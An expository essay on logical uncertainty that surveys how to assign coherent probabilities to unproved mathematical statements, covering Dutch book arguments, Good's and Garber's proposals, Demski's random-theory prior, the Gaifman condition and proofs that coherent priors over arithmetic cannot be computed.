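# Degrees of belief in unproved statements: logical uncertainty and weighted arguments

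## Uncertainty about statements that logic already settles

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts, including the results of computations that nobody has run. The usual example is a remote digit of π. Most people would say there is about one chance in ten that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7, and would bet accordingly. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that this answer is odd, because the digits of π are fixed, not random. No general theorem justifies the 1/10 either, since nobody has proved that π is normal in base 10 (roughly, that every block of digits turns up as often as it would among random digits). Computing the digit would end the uncertainty, but as far as Yuan knows, nobody has the resources to do it in a reasonable time.

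The standard theory of probability rules out 1/10 as a degree of belief here, even though it seems sensible. Explaining why requires a few terms from logic.

### Proofs and coherent credences

A *sentence* is a formula with no free variables, so it is either true or false in a given mathematical structure. "Some prime is larger than 1,000" is a sentence, but "x is prime" is not, because its truth depends on x. A *theory* is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe zero, the step from each natural number to the next, addition, and multiplication, and also include the principle of induction. A *proof* is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it line by line. A *theorem* is a sentence that has a proof, and a sentence is *refutable*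 if its negation is a theorem.

π is not a natural number, but a program that prints its digits works on natural numbers, and one can turn any finite run of such a program into a proof in PA. It follows that of the ten sentences "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 0", "… is a 1" and so on, one is a theorem and the other nine are refutable. The proof may be far too long for anyone to write down. That makes no difference to its being a proof.

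A *credence* is a degree of belief in a sentence, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Write P(φ) for the credence in φ. Credences are *coherent* if they obey the probability axioms with respect to all logical relations, which Yuan spells out as three conditions:

- P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a trivial truth such as "0 = 0".
- Logically equivalent sentences get the same credence.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any φ and ψ.

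Suppose a coherent reasoner accepts PA, meaning it gives credence 1 to any finite conjunction of PA's axioms. Let φ be a theorem of PA. The proof of φ uses finitely many axioms; let α be their conjunction.

1. Put ⊤ for both sentences in the last condition. Then P(⊤) = P(⊤) + P(contradiction), so a contradiction gets credence 0.
2. Since φ follows from α, "α and not φ" is a contradiction. Hence 1 = P(α) = P(α and φ) + 0.
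3. P(φ) = P(φ and α) + P(φ and not α), which is at least 1. So P(φ) = 1.

If φ is refutable, the same steps give "not φ" credence 1, so φ has credence 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a more general result that does not require the axioms to be certain. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion (1 minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This bound does not depend on the length of the proof or on whether anyone has found it.

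*Logical omniscience* is the idealization that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with a video-game player, Alexei, who can hold the entire game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game will respond to a given series of button presses.

Ten credences of 1/10, one for each possible digit, add up to 1. They are coherent on their own, and incoherent only when combined with the axioms of arithmetic.

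Some versions of the probability axioms, as the encyclopedia's entry *Dutch Book Arguments* notes, require certainty only about tautologies, the sentences that truth tables can verify. Even this weaker requirement seems too strong. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) describes a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to test Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The student is surely not irrational for being less than certain before starting the table, or for growing more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. Formulas with more letters take longer to check, since a formula with n letters needs 2ⁿ rows.

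### The betting argument

The best-known argument for coherence is about bets, and is due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. In an example from the encyclopedia's supplement on the subject, someone has credence 0.51 in a sentence S and also 0.51 in its negation. She will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if S is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if S is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so she spends $1.02 to get $1. A set of bets like this, which loses money however things turn out, is called a *Dutch book*.

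To apply the argument to π, suppose that the digit is a 3, although nobody knows it. Our reasoner gives 1/10 to "it is a 3", so she gives 9/10 to "it is not a 3". By the rule Pettigrew states, a credence of p in a sentence obliges her to pay any amount below p dollars for a bet that returns one dollar if the sentence is true. So she should pay 89 cents for a one-dollar bet on "it is not a 3". That bet returns nothing in every logically possible world, so she is certain to lose 89 cents.

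But the bookmaker has to know which bet to offer. If he is as ignorant as she is and sells her all ten bets of this form, he takes in $8.90 and pays out $9.

Pettigrew sets out a parallel argument, due to James Joyce, that uses accuracy in place of money. On this argument, credences are irrational if some alternative is closer to the truth in every possible world. The error is the sum of the squared distances from the truth. Credences of 1/10 in all ten sentences score 0.9, while certainty that the digit is a 3 scores 0 in every logically possible world. But a reasoner who has not computed the digit cannot pick out that alternative. If she chose a digit at random and became certain of it, she would score 2 nine times out of ten, or 1.8 on average, which is twice her original error.

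Both arguments depend on which worlds count as possible. Pettigrew credits the point to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who in 1967 proposed counting every world that the reasoner has not yet ruled out, by observation or by reasoning. On this view a bet is irrational only if it loses in all of those worlds, so the argument supports only a relaxed form of coherence, which becomes stricter as the reasoner proves more. This seems to me the right diagnosis of the π case, in which a person loses money to someone who calculates faster. A drawback is that a reasoner who has ruled out very little is under very few constraints.

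### Why Bayes' rule gives no way out

Bayes' rule revises the credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Bloom and Demski observe in *Logical Uncertainty* that the term P(E given H) already assumes that the reasoner knows what H implies. This is harmless with coin tosses, because anyone who understands the set-up can see what each hypothesis implies about the tosses. Working out what a physical theory implies can take years. Pettigrew discusses Einstein's gravitational field equations (H) and the anomalous drift in Mercury's orbit (E). Einstein was already certain of the drift, so P(E) = 1, and Bayes' rule leaves his credence in H unchanged. He learned that the equations entail the drift, but a coherent reasoner could not have learned this, because they would have been certain of it all along.

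The philosopher David Corfield gives a purely mathematical version in a comment below Yuan's essay. Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% confident in it. A friend then points out that the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring when the height is zero, a test that any correct formula must pass. If the person's prior credence that the formula was wrong but would still pass was 0.1, their credence that it would pass was 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and their credence in the formula rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. This reasoning is natural, but every credence in it is incoherent, because logic settles both whether the formula is right and whether it passes the test. A coherent reasoner would have started with a credence of 0 or 1 in each, and Bayes' rule never changes a credence of 0 or 1.

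Allowing intermediate credences while leaving the rest of the theory unchanged also fails. Bloom and Demski imagine a bet on whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is odd or even, with credence 1/2 on each. One of the two answers, Q, is false. Q therefore contradicts the axioms, and anything follows from a contradiction, including "I will win a billion dollars". With credence 1/2 in Q, the bet looks worth at least 500 million dollars. The mistake is to carry the credence in Q over to everything that Q implies, but coherence allows that step. Some part of coherence must be dropped, and it is difficult to say which.

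### Good's axiom and Savage's question

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the mathematician and statistician I. J. Good (1950) discussed an early example of the problem, the sentence "the millionth figure of π is a 7", which nobody had checked at the time. He thought it natural, at least for betting purposes, to put the probability at about 1/10, but conceded that he had to reject that judgment under his own theory, as under most others.

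Good's remedy was to change one axiom. Instead of requiring all equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities, he required this only *if you have seen that they are equivalent*. A theorem then gets probability 1 once the reasoner has proved it, and a set of beliefs becomes unreasonable only when the reasoner runs into a contradiction. Good thought the rest of his theory would go through in much the same way, though he did not work it out. He also thought the matter had practical importance, because chess players and applied mathematicians constantly assume things because they are very likely. For instance, they may assume that a sequence has nearly reached its limit because its last three terms are close together.

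The new axiom allows a probability of 1/10 but gives no reason to prefer it. A reasoner who assigned 0.91 to the digit being 7 and 0.01 to each of the others would also satisfy the axiom.

In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), the statistician L. J. Savage used the same example to raise the problem of cost. To comply fully with the theory, someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would lead to paradox. Hacking opened his reply with this passage and added that the problem is entirely general.

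### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Some sentences are neither provable nor refutable in PA. The standard example is the sentence that expresses PA's own consistency. A coherent reasoner, even an omniscient one, could have a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in such a sentence. Yuan cites a theorem, which he believes is due to Haim Gaifman, that describes these credences exactly. A *model* of PA is a structure in which all the axioms hold, and PA has many different models. A coherent credence function that accepts PA amounts to a probability distribution over these models, where P(φ) is the probability that φ is true in a model drawn at random, so the uncertainty is about which model is the real one.

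The digits of π are the same in all models of PA, so no distribution over models can represent doubt about them. The same is true of any decidable sentence that nobody has decided, such as whether a particular large number N is prime. Yuan notes that before any tests, a reasonable guess for the probability that N is prime is 1/ln N, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰. Noticing that N is odd doubles this to about 1 in 115, a sensible revision made without observing the outside world.

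We may not know which situation applies to a famous conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. A single counterexample would refute it, but if it is true, PA might not be strong enough to prove it, so a credence in it can mix both kinds of doubt.

A separate question is how much one inconclusive argument should count. Take the Fermat numbers, 2^(2ⁿ) + 1. They are prime for n = 0 to 4, and nobody knows of another prime among them. Applying the 1/ln N guess to all the later ones and adding the results gives an expected number of further primes of about 0.09. (Yuan mentions a published argument of this kind by Boklan and Conway; this is the crudest version.) The calculation supports the conjecture that there are no more, but does not prove it. It is defeasible, meaning that further arguments can overturn it even if none of its steps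 was a mistake. For example, the prime factors of Fermat numbers have a special form, which rules out small divisors and so raises the estimate.

Good measured the weight of evidence by the change in the logarithm of the odds. In Corfield's example, the friend's remark raises the odds on the formula from 1:1 to 5:1, so its weight is log 5, or about 0.7 in base 10. The resulting credence also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at 1:99 would end at 5:99, still under 5%. The weight of the remark also does not determine how to count a further argument that partly repeats it.

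### What a good method should do

A method for assigning credences to unproved sentences should at least assign 1 to a sentence with a known proof and 0 to one with a known refutation, and its credences should be consistent with the logical relations the reasoner has noticed. Good's axiom guarantees roughly this much. But a method that assigns no credence to a sentence until a proof is found does this too, so the requirement is not enough.

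The method should also use patterns. Among the known digits of π, 7 appears about as often as any other digit, which is presumably why 1/10 seems right and 0.91 does not. One proposal does this with a market in sentences, where a betting program would profit from any pattern that the prices ignored.

A reasoner should combine arguments for and against an unproved sentence without counting the same consideration twice, and it should revise its credences sensibly as new arguments arrive. Mathematicians do this in ways that are hard to formalize. Corfield quotes John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about which three-dimensional spaces are spheres. Experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture and gave evidence for the broader one. A consensus then formed that both were true, although Thurston's work had no direct bearing on Poincaré's original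 claim.

The reasoner must also do all of this in feasible time. Checking a large stock of credences against one another is itself a computation, so Savage's objection to computing the digit applies here too. If working out the right credence costs more than the bet is worth, the reasoner would do better to guess.

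## Probabilities over every sentence, and why no program can compute them

A reasoner with no limits on its thinking could be coherent about every sentence of arithmetic at once, and would be in doubt only about sentences that PA leaves open. Such credences exist, and there are known ways to define them. They could serve as a target for a limited reasoner, but no program can compute them, even slowly. If one could, dealing with logical uncertainty would mean approximating a known quantity, as with π.

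### From sentences to complete theories

Gaifman's theorem turns a coherent credence function that accepts PA into a probability distribution over models of PA. Different models can make exactly the same sentences true, and only those sentences matter here, so we can replace each model with the set of sentences it makes true. This set is consistent, and it is *complete*, meaning that for every sentence it contains either the sentence or its negation. A complete and consistent theory that includes PA is called a *completion* of PA. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove the form of the theorem in which coherent credence functions that accept PA correspond exactly to probability distributions over completions of PA.

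One direction is easy to prove. Given a distribution over completions, let P(φ) be the probability that a completion drawn at random from it contains φ. Every completion contains all the theorems, so theorems get probability 1. No completion contains two incompatible sentences, so the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities.

For the other direction, we list all sentences as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and decide them in order. We accept φ₁ with probability P(φ₁), and otherwise accept its negation. We then choose between each later sentence and its negation, using the probabilities P gives them conditional on the earlier choices. Because P is coherent, the probabilities of the two ways to extend a sequence of choices add up to the probability of that sequence. Any contradiction with PA would appear after finitely many choices, because a proof has finitely many lines,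 and P gives every such contradictory sequence probability 0. So with probability 1 the choices form a completion of PA, and that completion contains φ with probability P(φ).

On this picture, conditioning on a sentence means throwing out the completions that lack it and rescaling the rest.

The simplest coherent credence function puts all its weight on one completion. The Lindenbaum construction builds such a completion by going down the list and adding each sentence unless PA and the sentences already added refute it, in which case it adds the negation. The resulting credence function gives every sentence a credence of 0 or 1, so conditioning changes nothing.

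### Demski's random theories

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, spreads the weight more widely by drawing sentences at random. He uses a generator that puts a sentence together piece by piece, choosing each piece of grammar with a fixed probability. Symbols such as variables carry numbers, which the generator writes digit by digit, with a chance of 1/11 for each of the ten digits and 1/11 for stopping. Every sentence has some chance of coming out, and long sentences generally have a much smaller chance than short ones. The theory then grows as follows:

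1. Draw a sentence.
2. If it contradicts the sentences kept so far, throw it away. Otherwise keep it.
3. Go back to step 1, and never stop.

P(φ) is the probability that φ is eventually kept. Demski starts with no sentences, but to get a prior that accepts PA, one can start with PA's axioms.

These probabilities are coherent. A theorem never contradicts the sentences kept so far and is eventually drawn in an endless series of draws, so it gets probability 1. A refutable sentence is never kept, so it gets probability 0. If the theory contains φ, and φ implies ψ, then no sentence that contradicts ψ can be kept, so ψ is eventually drawn and kept too. By similar reasoning, the theory contains "φ or ψ" exactly when it contains at least one of the two, which gives the usual addition rule.

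Suppose φ is undecidable, and each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing φ and a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing "not φ". If no other sentences mattered, P(φ) would be 2/3, because whichever of the two is drawn first excludes the other. In fact, many other sentences also settle φ one way or the other, and some of them are likely to be drawn first. Still, φ has an advantage over its negation because it is one symbol shorter, and a sentence's length is hard to defend as a reason to believe it.

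No program can carry out step 2 as stated, because no general procedure can tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation works in rounds. In round t, the program draws sentences one at a time. After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for time t and drops the latest sentence if it finds one. The round ends when φ or its negation turns up. As the rounds go on, the share that end with φ converges to P(φ), because the program finds any given contradiction once t is large enough.

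Before it converges, the approximation is not logically omniscient. For example, Mersenne believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime, but Frank Cole split it into two factors in 1903. The program treats the number's primality like any other open question in a round too short for it to find a refutation. Demski sees this as a partial answer to the problem of logical omniscience.

Later versions replace the grammar with computer programs. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents one that Demski developed with Benja Fallenstein and the post's author. It feeds random bits to a universal machine, reads the output as a list of sentences, and keeps the list if it is consistent with the sentences already kept. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this version does not predict observations as well as Solomonoff induction, which mixes the predictions of all programs and favours short ones.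 The argument is a sketch with an acknowledged gap.

### Laws with infinitely many instances

Demski concedes that under his prior, credence in a general law need not approach 1, however many of its instances are confirmed.

A prior can easily give a general law probability 0, because the law has infinitely many instances. Let F be a property of numbers, and suppose that under some prior F(0), F(1), F(2), ... are independent and each has probability 0.99. The law "every x has F" implies the first n instances, so its probability is at most 0.99ⁿ. For n = 1,000 that is about 0.00004, and since n has no upper limit, the law gets probability 0. Any other fixed probability below 1 gives the same result. The law can still have positive probability under independence if the probabilities of the instances approach 1 fast enough. This happens for the Fermat numbers, where the law that there are no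 further primes has a probability of about 0.91.

Evidence cannot raise a probability of 0. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which each raven is black with probability 1/2, independently of the others. After seeing a million black ravens, the reasoner still assigns probability 1/2 to the next one being black and remains certain that a non-black raven exists somewhere.

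The cure is to give the law itself some probability from the start. In a paper of 1982, Gaifman and Marc Snir called a prior *non-dogmatic* if it gives positive probability to every sentence that could be true. Suppose a prior gives probability 0.01 to the law that all ravens are black, and spreads the other 0.99 over independent ravens as before. After n black ravens, the credence in the law is

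0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 2⁻ⁿ),

which is about 91% after ten ravens and 99.99% after twenty.

The credence in a law after n instances is P(law) divided by P(first n instances). It approaches 1 only if P(law) is positive and P(first n instances) falls to P(law) as n grows. The second requirement is the *Gaifman condition*, which Gaifman introduced in 1964. The usual statement is that the probability of "some x has F" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability of "F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)". Equivalently, the probability of "every x has F" is the limit of the probability of "F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)".

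Coherence does not guarantee this. Some models of PA contain nonstandard numbers, which come after all of 0, 1, 2, … and have no numerals naming them. An added property F, such as "the x-th raven is black", can hold for every ordinary number in such a model but fail for a nonstandard one, so that all the instances are true and the law is false. If a prior gives 0.01 to the law and another 0.01 to cases of this kind, no number of instances can raise the credence in the law above 1/2. Demski's random theories include such cases, because "some x lacks F" may come up early and the instances never contradict it.

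Hutter and colleagues construct a prior that is non-dogmatic, in a slightly weakened sense, and also satisfies the Gaifman condition. They work in higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals, and they use what they call *separating* models. In these, roughly, any counterexample to a law has a name. The construction has three steps:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model.
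2. For the i-th sentence on the list, choose one such model and give it weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1.
3. Let P(φ) be the total weight of the chosen models in which φ is true.

The i-th sentence gets a positive probability, at least 1/(i(i + 1)). The Gaifman condition holds because models with counterexamples that have no name get no weight. Hutter and colleagues also prove that a prior can confirm every general law that has a separating model if and only if the prior has both of these properties.

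A second recipe lists the sentences that have any model at all, so it gives positive probability to more sentences. But it can violate the Gaifman condition, and in some languages no fully non-dogmatic prior can satisfy that condition. Suppose *a* is the only name in the language. The sentence "*a* has F, but something lacks F" has a model with a second, unnamed element, so a fully non-dogmatic prior must give it a positive probability. The Gaifman condition gives it the same probability as "*a* has F, but *a* lacks F", which is 0.

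The order of the list is arbitrary, and whichever sentence comes first gets a probability of at least 1/2. So the recipe ensures that laws can be learned eventually but gives little guidance on what to believe before then. It is also not an algorithm, because there is no general way to find out which sentences belong on the list. If the list were known, the first 99 models would determine every credence to within 0.01, since the weights after the m-th add up to 1/(m + 1).

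### The Gaifman condition in arithmetic

The Gaifman condition lets a reasoner learn laws about ravens from their instances, but in pure arithmetic it leaves the reasoner nothing to learn. For example, PA's consistency sentence is the statement that no number codes a proof of a contradiction from PA's axioms. If PA is consistent, it can prove for each number that the number codes no such proof, since this takes only a finite check. Every instance therefore has probability 1, and the Gaifman condition gives the consistency sentence probability 1 as well, although PA does not prove it.

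Mercier and colleagues show that the same thing happens with every sentence of arithmetic:

1. If all the quantifiers in a sentence have explicit bounds, as in "some x below 1,000 has F", then a finite calculation settles it, and PA can reproduce the calculation. The sentence gets probability 1 if it is true of the ordinary numbers and 0 if it is false.
2. Next take "some x has F", where F is a property of the kind that step 1 covers. If the sentence is true, one of its instances has probability 1, and so does the sentence. If it is false, all its instances have probability 0, and so do all finite disjunctions of them. By the Gaifman condition, the sentence also gets 0.
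3. "Every x has F" is the negation of "some x lacks F", so its probability also matches its truth value.
4. The same reasoning covers each further quantifier.

A coherent prior that accepts PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition therefore gives Goldbach's conjecture a credence of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Using such a prior would require knowing every arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true arithmetical sentences. Any function that a program can compute, or can approach by endless revision, has a defining formula. So no program can compute the prior or approach it by endless revision.

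Mercier and colleagues place this result in a debate that the philosopher Hilary Putnam began in the 1950s. Putnam wanted a theory of inductive reasoning with a language rich enough to state scientific hypotheses and probabilities accessible enough to serve as the design of a "learning machine". Gaifman and Snir's 1982 framework partly achieved this. It adds empirical predicates, such as "the x-th raven is black", to the language of arithmetic. All its models share the ordinary numbers, so every arithmetical truth has probability 1 from the outset.

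Gaifman and Snir knew that this makes the full prior undefinable. They proposed to count a prior as definable if its values on simple combinations of facts about particular individuals were definable, since those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that such combinations contain hardly any arithmetic, which defeats the purpose of using a rich language.

Mercier and colleagues say that one cannot keep the ordinary numbers as the fixed domain of every model and drop only the Gaifman condition, because a fixed domain implies the condition. If 0, 1, 2, … are the only elements, then "some x has F" is true exactly when at least one of F(0), F(1), F(2), … is true, so its probability should be the limit of the probabilities of the finite disjunctions "F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)" as n grows.

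That last step assumes that probabilities add up over infinitely many incompatible cases. Mercier and colleagues claim the result even for priors that are only required to add up over finitely many, but that version is false. Let Mₖ be the model in which every raven is black except the k-th. Since the sentences form a single list, there is an increasing sequence of values of k along which each sentence eventually stays true or stays false. Each sentence gets probability 1 if it eventually stays true and 0 if it eventually stays false. These credences obey all the finite rules, yet "some raven is not black" gets 1 while "the k-th raven is not black" gets 0 for every k.

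Hutter and colleagues had already pointed out that adding up over infinitely many cases depends on the Gaifman condition in this setting. The error does not affect the conclusion about arithmetic, because a framework that fixes the ordinary numbers makes every arithmetical truth certain anyway. A framework with accessible credences has to readmit nonstandard models and require coherence only with what PA proves.

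### Why a coherent prior cannot be computed

A prior P is *computable* if some program, given any sentence φ and any margin of error, returns a number within that margin of P(φ). No coherent prior that accepts PA is computable.

A prior may give probability 1 to sentences that are not theorems, so knowing which sentences get 1 need not reveal which are provable. The fact that no program can decide which sentences are theorems is therefore not enough to rule out a program for P. The proof instead follows a single path down the tree of choices described earlier. Suppose there were such a program.

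1. List all sentences as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Let γ be the conjunction of the sentences chosen so far, starting with a trivial truth. At the start, P(γ) = 1.
2. When the turn of φₙ comes, P(γ) is positive and equals P(γ and φₙ) + P(γ and not φₙ). So at least one of the two terms is positive.
3. Compute both terms to within 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, until one of the estimates exceeds its margin of error. That term must be positive. Choose φₙ or its negation accordingly, and go on to the next sentence. (No finite computation might ever confirm that the other term is exactly 0, but the method does not need to know.)
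4. Every conjunction chosen has positive probability, so PA refutes none of them. The chosen sentences are therefore consistent with PA. They include every theorem of PA, since the negation of a theorem has probability 0, and they decide every sentence.

The program would thus compute a completion of PA. By the Gödel–Rosser theorem, this is impossible, and the part needed here has a short proof. Suppose a program could decide which sentences belong to some completion T. Let D be a program that prints 1 if T contains the sentence "D prints 0" and prints 0 otherwise. (A standard trick lets a program refer to its own code.) D always finishes, so PA proves what it prints. If T contains "D prints 0", then D prints 1 and PA proves that D does not print 0, so T is inconsistent. If T does not contain the sentence, then D prints 0 and PA proves this, so T does contain it. Both cases are contradictory,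 so no program can compute a completion of PA.

Mercier and colleagues also rule out priors for which a program supplies only ever-better lower bounds, or only ever-better upper bounds. Because P(φ) = 1 − P(not φ), a lower bound on P(not φ) gives an upper bound on P(φ), and vice versa. A program that supplied either kind of bound could therefore close in on P(φ) from both sides and compute it to any accuracy.

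### Credences that settle down eventually

Mercier and colleagues prove that some coherent priors are still computable in a weaker sense. These priors are *computable in the limit*, which means that some program, given a sentence, outputs an endless series of guesses that converges to the sentence's probability. The proof starts from the Lindenbaum construction, which a program can run provisionally by accepting each sentence until it finds a refutation. It then switches to the sentence's negation and reconsiders all the later sentences. The program can revise its verdicts on the first n sentences at most 2ⁿ − 1 times, so every verdict eventually settles.

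The result is a single completion, with all credences 0 or 1. To get intermediate credences, Mercier and colleagues start the construction from several sets of assumptions about the empirical predicates and take a weighted average of the results. The same method works for arithmetic. One run could start from PA plus its consistency sentence and another from PA plus the negation of that sentence, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Conditioning can then change credences, which it cannot do when they are all 0 or 1. Demski had already shown how to approach a coherent prior in a similar way, using rounds of random drawing.

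There is a limit to how accurate such credences can be. Some open problems, such as Goldbach's conjecture, have the form "for all x, F(x)", where F is a property that one can check by calculation. Others have the form "for all x there is a y such that F(x, y)". The conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by 2) has this second form, since it says that above every number there is such a pair. Will Sawin, then at Princeton, and Demski found a trade-off between the two forms at a workshop in July 2013. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the workshop, announced their paper in *New report* (2014). Suppose that a computable method's credence in each true "for all" statement approaches 1 as the number of observed instances grows, and that the method also satisfies some plausible coherence conditions. Then, according to the abstract that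 MIRI published, it must give arbitrarily low limiting credences to some short, true statements of the "for all there is" form.

A simple argument shows why something has to give. Let the limiting credences be coherent, and let every true "for all" statement get 1.

- Consider a statement of the form "there is an x such that for all y, G(x, y)". If it is true, then "for all y, G(x, y)" is true for some particular x and gets credence 1, so the whole statement gets 1 too.
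- If it is false, its negation is a true "for all there is" statement. Suppose every such truth got a credence of at least 0.01. Then the original statement would get at most 0.99.
- By watching whether the credences settle at 1 or at 0.99 and below, a program could eventually reach the right verdict on every statement of this form. It is a standard result that no program can, even if it may change its mind any finite number of times.

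The same reasoning applies to any positive threshold in place of 0.01. It does not show that any particular statement, such as the twin prime conjecture, gets a low credence. But confidence in "for all" statements makes a prior harder to compute. The first prior of Hutter and colleagues is not computable even in the limit. Demski's prior avoids this problem by not becoming certain of every law.

When a prior can be computed only in the limit, a program's convergence to the right credences doesn't guarantee that any guess we live to see will be accurate. We could replace the program's first trillion guesses with 1/2, and it would still converge to the same credences. The Lindenbaum construction allows at most 2ⁿ − 1 changes, but they can happen at any time, so a verdict that has stood for a century may still be overturned by a refutation.

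Mercier and colleagues contrast this with large-sample statistics, which also relies on results about infinitely long runs. A pollster who asks 1,000 randomly chosen people can state a margin of error of about three percentage points and knows how it shrinks as the sample grows. For a coherent prior that accepts PA, no general method can find such a margin, because the guesses and the margins together would compute the prior. Conditional credences have the same problem, since each is a ratio of two quantities with unknown errors.

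Mercier and colleagues conclude that, for finite beings, a prior computable only in the limit is as useless as one that arithmetic cannot define at all. They are right about the guarantee of convergence, but a method can have other merits at finite times. Logical induction, for example, judges credences by how well they hold up against betting programs along the way. Mercier and colleagues suggest giving up coherence with everything PA proves. One could require only that a reasoner who has learned both A and that A implies B be certain of B. Gaifman made a similar proposal in 2004, in which credences need to respect only deductions whose steps all belong to a limited set of sentences.

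## Updating on proofs with a limited stock of sentences

A reasoner that cannot respect everything PA proves can still respect the logical connections it has noticed. In Hacking's proposal, for example, a reasoner that learns a proof rules out some of the worlds it had considered possible. *Logical Induction*, the paper that proposed the market in sentences, describes the change as relaxing the single rule that a coherent reasoner cannot be more confident of A than of B if A implies B. Hacking, and later Demski and the computer scientist Paul Christiano, apply this rule only once the reasoner has proved the implication.

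### Removing rows from a truth table

Let G be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. Let T be the claim that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. Suppose someone has thought about both but has seen no connection between them. Her credences might look like the third column here:

| G | T | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.40 | 0.444 |
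| true | false | 0.10 | 0 |
| false | true | 0.20 | 0.222 |
| false | false | 0.30 | 0.333 |

Her credence is 0.5 in G and 0.6 in T. Then she notices that subtracting 3 from an odd number above 5 leaves an even number above 2. If G is true, that even number is a sum of two primes, and adding the 3 back gives a sum of three primes. So G implies T, and the second row, where G is true and T is false, is impossible. Conditioning sets its weight to 0 and divides the other three weights by 0.9. Her credence in G falls to 0.44, because G was true in the row she ruled out, and her credence in T rises to 0.67.

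Suppose she then learns T, for which Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013. This rules out the last row too, and her credence in G rises to 2/3. She would have reached the same figure by learning T alone, since T also rules out the second row.

The table does not show where the starting weights come from. *Logical Induction* criticizes the whole family of proposals for this gap, because they suspend a constraint until a proof is found but leave open what the credences should be before then.

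### Implications as sentences of their own

In a truth table, "G implies T" means only "G is false or T is true". This is too weak to express Einstein's discovery that his field equations *entailed* the drift in Mercury's orbit. He already knew that the drift occurred, so he already knew that "the equations are false or the drift occurs" was true.

The philosopher Daniel Garber dealt with this in 1983, in "Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory". For each pair of sentences A and B he added a new atomic sentence, "A entails B", which gets its own column in the truth table. The reasoner has to obey truth-table logic and one further condition:

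P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

Any row where A and "A entails B" are true but B is false gets weight 0. Apart from this constraint, "A entails B" can have any credence, even if the entailment holds.

Let H be the field equations and X the sentence "H entails the drift of Mercury's perihelion". Suppose Einstein's weights were 0.15 for H and X both true, 0.05 for H alone, 0.25 for X alone and 0.55 for neither. His credence in H was 0.2. When he learned X, he ruled out the two cases where X is false, and his credence in H rose to 0.15/0.40, or 0.375. So on Garber's account, a derivation can confirm a theory even when the derived fact was already known.

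If we swap the 0.15 and the 0.05, though, learning X lowers the credence in H from 0.2 to about 0.17, and Garber's conditions also allow this. He showed that learning an entailment can count in favour of a theory, which is impossible with coherent credences, but he did not show that it should.

Gaifman's 2004 paper "Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements" instead limits the reasoner to deductions in which every line comes from a finite stock of sentences. The proof that G implies T uses the statement that every odd number above 5 is 3 more than an even number above 2. If the stock contains G and T but not that statement, the second row of the table keeps its weight. A larger stock allows more deductions and represents a reasoner with more resources.

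When the stock grows, the reasoner cannot update by conditioning alone, because she had no credence in the new sentence to condition on. She first has to divide each row's weight between the case where the sentence is true and the case where it is false, and Bayes' rule does not determine the division.

### The cost of checking

Even truth-table coherence can take a lot of computation to check. A set of credences is coherent if some assignment of weights to the rows of the truth table produces all of them, and a table for 50 letters has about 10¹⁵ rows. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is *NP-complete*. This means a correct "yes" has a short certificate, but a fast general method would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

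In outline, the first half of this claim holds because any 50 coherent credences can be produced by weights on at most 51 rows, so someone who had found those rows could list them and let others check the sums. For the second half, suppose the reasoner gives credence 1 to every sentence on a list. Her credences are coherent exactly when some row makes all the sentences true. Deciding whether such a row exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

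Savage's worry about how much effort thinking takes therefore applies to a reasoner who ignores quantifiers and arithmetic. Christiano's 2014 report, "Non-omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics", addresses this worry. In the abstract that MIRI published, he offers a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. He says the main technical difficulty is relaxing the consistency requirements enough for a limited reasoner to meet them without losing useful inferences.

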